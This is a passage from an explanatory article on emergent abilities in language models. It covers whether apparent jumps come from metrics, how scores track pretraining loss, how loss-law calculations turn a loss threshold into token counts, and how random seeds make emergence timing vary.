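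None of the numbers from the synthetic experiments can be applied to web text, because nobody knows how to divide it into tasks. A biography could count as one task or as hundreds, so a threshold of 16,384 tasks can't be converted into tokens. The experiments also keep the number of tasks fixed as training continues, while a growing web corpus usually adds new subjects, formats and rare words. The risk of too much data with too little variety therefore applies more to repeated passes over a narrow corpus than to a larger web crawl.

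Patterns that recur within a passage also seem to matter in real text, since breaking them did so much damage. There is some evidence that variety helps too, as HyperCLOVA did better with 6 billion tokens from all its sources than with 150 billion from two of them. But those two sources may have lacked the right kind of text, as corpora without bilingual documents did for translation. A varied corpus may help partly because it is more likely to include the text a particular task needs.

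## How much data does an emergent ability need?

Even a varied corpus can be too small for a particular task, but it is easy to misjudge how much text an ability needs. If a model scores at chance after 100 billion tokens and well above chance after a trillion, the required amount may seem to lie between the two. However, the scoring method can produce a jump, and the change might come at a different point in a second training run.

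### Most emergence curves vary model size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their charts show scores against training compute or the number of parameters. They did not plot scores against the amount of text, because many developers had trained every model in a family on the same amount. These are some of the thresholds they list, with token counts added:

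| Ability | First model above chance | Parameters | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| MMLU, average of all 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| WiC (word meanings) | PaLM | 540 billion | 0.8 trillion |

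The figure for PaLM is calculated from its training compute, assuming about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By the same calculation, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on about as much text as the largest PaLM, but it still scored at chance on WiC. The smaller GPT-3 models were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, like the largest one, but got almost none of the sums right. These are therefore thresholds in model size, and they don't show how much data the abilities require.

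Wei and colleagues expect that better training text could make an ability emerge in smaller models or with less compute. They don't claim that any ability requires a specific scale.

### A jump that comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the metric. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. In this made-up example, p rises by 10 points with each doubling of the training text:

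| Tokens processed | Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 50 billion | 60% | 4 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 100 billion | 70% | 3 | 2.8% | 6 |
| 200 billion | 80% | 2 | 10.7% | 21 |
| 400 billion | 90% | 1 | 34.9% | 70 |

The first doubling of the pretraining data adds half a point to exact match, and the last adds 24 points. With 200 test questions, the first model would most likely get none right, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether. The number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily, by one with each doubling.

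Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two demonstrations. When the answer had four or five digits, exact match jumped between model sizes, but the number of token edits needed to correct the answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right.

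"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 220 tasks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. With about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are also some 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family in which a jump could appear by chance.

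An all-or-nothing metric can make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues trained transformers of increasing size to classify Omniglot characters, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have genuine emergent abilities, and that their work explains only some of the reported ones. Exact match can also be the right metric, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Someone who needs correct sums gains most from the last doubling in the table, even though nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

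Partial credit doesn't explain every case either. Some of Wei and colleagues' examples of emergence are classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They had already noted that exact match can hide gradual progress, and they found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the right answer improved even among small models that scored near chance. But the loss curves did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise.

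More recently, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sharp changes on continuous measures too, with several jumping simultaneously during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It is still unclear which of the remaining cases reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

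### Plotting scores against loss

A model's progress in training depends on both its parameter count and the number of tokens it has seen. LLaMA-13B, for example, scored higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after training on about three times as much text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots scores against pretraining loss, which reflects both.

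"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" describes models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. A checkpoint was evaluated about every 43 billion tokens on 12 tests, most of them with demonstrations. On each test, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against pretraining loss. A small model trained on more text scored about the same as a large model that had reached the same loss with less.

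Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule, and the final scores again fell largely on common curves. This makes the result more convincing, because it doesn't depend on checkpoints taken while the learning rate was still high.

On eight of the tests, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K maths problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then climbed gradually. All 28 smaller models were still near chance on these four tests.

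The difficulty of choosing the right letter may explain some of this, as it probably does for other models that score near chance on MMLU. It can't explain all of it, because GSM8K requires a written answer. RACE uses a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, yet scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues think the four late tests are simply harder.

They tested whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing scoring by using two continuous measures on MMLU and C-Eval. The first, the probability of the right option, started to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that some jumps in the performance of LaMDA, a Google model, disappeared when measured with this score.

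The Brier score needs care. Take two models that ignore the question, one always certain of option A and the other giving each of the four options 25%:

```
Certain of A, and A is right (1 question in 4):  0
Certain of A, and A is wrong (3 in 4):           1^2 + 1^2 = 2
Average:                                         0.75 x 2 = 1.5

25% for each option:                             0.75^2 + 3 x 0.25^2 = 0.75
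```

On four-choice questions, a model that switches from random guessing with full confidence to giving every option equal probability halves its expected Brier score, from 1.5 to 0.75, without learning any answers. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score fell before the loss reached 2.2, but it dropped below 0.75 only after that. A smooth improvement on a continuous metric therefore does not always mean that the ability has improved.

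Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. They found a kink in the accuracy curve, where a flat stretch turns into a gradual rise. That is much weaker than a sudden jump, but it is still a problem for forecasting, since nothing in the flat stretch indicates where it will end.

### The same pattern in OPT

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found a similar relationship in six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the same corpus for 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. With two demonstrations per prompt, the average score on 74 multiple-choice BIG-Bench tasks tracked validation perplexity. Models of different sizes scored about the same at a given perplexity, but larger models scored higher at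 a given token count.

On six tasks with apparent breakthroughs, scores rose strongly once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of 2.08 nats). Before that, the models had been assigning increasing probability to both the right and wrong answers. Accuracy improved when the gap between the two probabilities started to widen. The loss on the right answer alone can therefore fall smoothly while a model still can't choose between the options.

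Scores on the breakthrough tasks appeared to jump abruptly when Xia and colleagues compared only the finished models. Across checkpoints, the scores fluctuated but grew fairly smoothly, so some of the abruptness came from comparing only six model sizes. Such wide gaps between measurements can't explain the threshold Du and colleagues found, because their checkpoints were closely spaced.

Newer experiments support the link between loss and scores, within limits. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of expanding a limited corpus, fell on a single curve of task performance against validation loss. But for difficult tests such as GSM8K, it measured performance as the loss on the reference answer, so the curve can't show when accuracy rises above chance. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama models with Mamba,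 which has a very different architecture. When both reached a similar loss on the same pretraining data, they also had similar losses on many test tasks.

### When loss is misleading

Perplexity predicts few-shot performance only when the models being compared were trained on the same corpus. HyperCLOVA models trained on different sources could have low perplexity and still fail at few-shot tasks. Du and colleagues and Xia and colleagues each used a single corpus, so their results don't contradict this finding.

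Architecture can also matter, despite the close match between Llama and Mamba. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a standard design for very deep transformers with a new one called Keel. In one setting, the standard model had a slightly lower training loss than Keel but did worse on downstream tasks. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that lower pretraining loss consistently went with better scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but not always on GSM8K, where the number of parameters active per token also mattered. A threshold measured in ordinary transformers may therefore not apply to the many recent open models that use mixture-of-experts.

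Even the loss on the test answers can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 500 demonstrations of competition maths problems. Accuracy peaked at about 125 demonstrations and then fell, but the loss on the reference solutions did not rise. When the model was tested on GSM8K with demonstrations from a different set of problems, accuracy kept improving while the loss on the GSM8K solutions barely changed. A problem can have many correct solutions, and the loss measures the probability of only one of them. The experiment varied the prompt and not the pretraining, so it is a reason to be careful about using loss as a substitute for accuracy, but it is not evidence against Du and colleagues' curves.

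### From a loss of 2.2 to a number of tokens

If an ability appears at a certain loss, the number of tokens it needs depends on the size of the model. The loss law from the first section shows by how much. These are the constants in the rounded form in which Hoffmann and colleagues published the law in 2022:

```
Loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

1 billion parameters
  Size term:             406.4 / (1 billion)^0.34 = 0.354
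  Left for the text:     2.2 - 1.69 - 0.354       = 0.156
  Tokens:                (410.7 / 0.156)^(1/0.28) = 1.6 trillion

7 billion parameters
  Size term:             406.4 / (7 billion)^0.34 = 0.183
  Left for the text:     2.2 - 1.69 - 0.183       = 0.327
  Tokens:                (410.7 / 0.327)^(1/0.28) = 0.12 trillion
```

The smaller model needs about 14 times as much text and about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. A model with fewer than about 0.34 billion parameters never reaches a loss of 2.2, however much text it processes, because the size term alone is more than 0.51. The amount of data this ability needs therefore depends on the model's size, even if the loss threshold is exactly right.

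The result for the 1-billion-parameter model is also very fragile, because the size term leaves so little room:

| Constants and target loss | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Smallest model that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded; 2.2 | 1.6 trillion | 0.12 trillion | 0.34 billion |
| 2022, more digits; 2.2 | 1.3 trillion | 0.08 trillion | 0.36 billion |
| 2024 re-estimate; 2.2 | 26 trillion | 0.09 trillion | 0.82 billion |
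| 2022, rounded; 2.3 | 0.28 trillion | 0.04 trillion | 0.20 billion |
| 2022, rounded; 2.1 | 64 trillion | 0.43 trillion | 0.65 billion |

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the smaller model needs 26 trillion tokens instead of 1.6 trillion. Moving the threshold by 0.1 nats has a similarly large effect. Either change moves the estimate for the larger model by at most a factor of about four.

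This is only an illustration, because a loss of 2.2 nats per token on one corpus isn't equivalent to the same loss on another. Code is easier to predict than conversation, so a corpus with more code would have a lower average loss. The tokenizer matters too. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a text into 15 trillion tokens and another cuts it into 12.5 trillion. A model that predicts the whole text equally well with both has the same total loss, but the second tokenizer spreads it over fewer tokens, so a loss of 2.2 per token with the first becomes 2.64 with the second.

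Real models show the mismatch. The 2022 law predicts a loss of 2.15 for a 6-billion-parameter model after 250 billion tokens, but Du and colleagues' model of that size was still near chance on MMLU at that point. The law predicts 2.05 for OPT-30B, which scored 26% with five demonstrations. To apply a loss threshold to a new model, developers would have to measure its loss and the old models' losses on the same validation text, and correct for differences between tokenizers.

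### Ten runs that differ only in their random start

The results so far give one outcome for each model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size started from different random weights (seeds).

In one task, the model sees a string in full, then sees it again without its last token and must supply the missing token. Baherwani and colleagues recorded the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the right token as most likely. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some seeds succeeded, while others still failed at the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens. The ability also appeared at different times among successful runs of the same size.

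Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads begin to form. Both results can be right, because a head that has begun to form may not yet be strong enough to produce the right answer.

The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues transferred attention patterns from the later checkpoint to the earlier one:

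1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that got it right and recorded how each attention head distributed its weight over the tokens.
2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, but made one head use the recorded weights. Everything else in the model stayed the same.
3. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the change raised the probability of the right token.
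4. They then transferred the patterns of up to 16 of the highest-ranked heads at once.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier model could already do most of what the task required once its heads attended to the right tokens. In the string task, the important heads included both parts of the induction mechanism.

The test is good evidence that attention patterns were what the model lacked on these prompts. Its main weakness is that the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure success. For different strings, the sets of important heads in the 410-million-parameter model overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets. So prompts share some important heads, but each also depends on heads of its own. All the tasks were elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues don't know whether larger models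 acquire more complex abilities in the same way.

Emergence times also differed between prompts for the same task. This may help reconcile the sharp jumps here with the smoother curves that Xia and colleagues found. If a model learns each of 100 test questions abruptly but at different times, its average score rises gradually.

Experiments on generated data suggest why the timing is so irregular. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The models took much longer to make any progress on longer rows, and on rows of 512 cells they made none in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the relevant cells, the models started learning almost at once. Models apparently have to search a long context for the few relevant tokens, and they may find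 them early, late or not at all.

### Success as a probability

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show that the amount of relevant text can change how likely a run is to succeed. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

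| Share of MMLU questions in the text | Result over 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score near 0% |
| 10% | Some runs score near 0%, others 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs score around chance (25%) or better |

A score near zero means the model didn't produce a valid option. With the 10% mixture, the runs formed two groups, and hardly any fell in between. The split also appeared in the loss on the right answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around chance or better with this mixture.

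This experiment differs quite a bit from ordinary pretraining, since most of the model had already been trained and the added text included practice for the test. But Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they trained small transformers from scratch on addition, with hundreds of seeds. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs grew gradually while the most common score jumped, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have seen a jump.

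The same problem affects a data threshold that comes from one run. Suppose that the chance of success rises steadily with the amount of text, and a researcher trains one separate model on each amount:

| Tokens processed | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success is here |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 10% | 10% |
| 100 billion | 30% | 27% |
| 200 billion | 60% | 38% |
| 400 billion | 90% | 23% |

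In the remaining 2% of cases, no run succeeds. Four researchers could thus report thresholds of 50, 100, 200 and 400 billion tokens for the same model, corpus and task without making a mistake. The share of runs that succeed at each number of tokens would be a more useful result, but estimating it takes many runs. Even if ten out of ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would still succeed 5% of the time.

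In the invented-language test, models first beat chance at between 0.8 and 4.1 trillion tokens. Each model had only one run, so there is no way to tell how much of that spread, if any, comes from the random seed.

### What a success, a failure or a plateau can show

If a model succeeds after training on a given amount of text, that amount was enough for that model, training mixture and test method, though another seed might need more. The full amount may not have been necessary, since a little suitable text can sometimes replace a lot of ordinary text, as it did for SmolLM2-1.7B in the invented-language test.

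A model can fail for reasons other than too little training text. It may be too small to reach the necessary loss, as in the calculation above, or its corpus may lack the right material. It may have learned the material but be unable to choose the letter of the right answer, or it may have had an unlucky random seed. More of the same text can even worsen performance, as it did in the regression experiments with too few different tasks.

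To show that an ability needed more training tokens, researchers would have to keep the model, data mixture and prompts fixed, and find that runs reliably fail with fewer tokens and reliably succeed with more. Checkpoints from one run can narrow down when the ability appeared in that run, but if the learning rate fell or the training text changed between checkpoints, the extra tokens may not be the cause.

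A plateau on one task is weak evidence of a plateau on another. In Du and colleagues' models, TriviaQA scores were already rising while the loss was above 2.2 and MMLU scores were still flat. Tasks also level off at different times, with predicted gains on ARC-Easy shrinking to a point per doubling long before those on TriviaQA do. Someone who stopped training because scores on one task were flat could miss most of the improvement on another.
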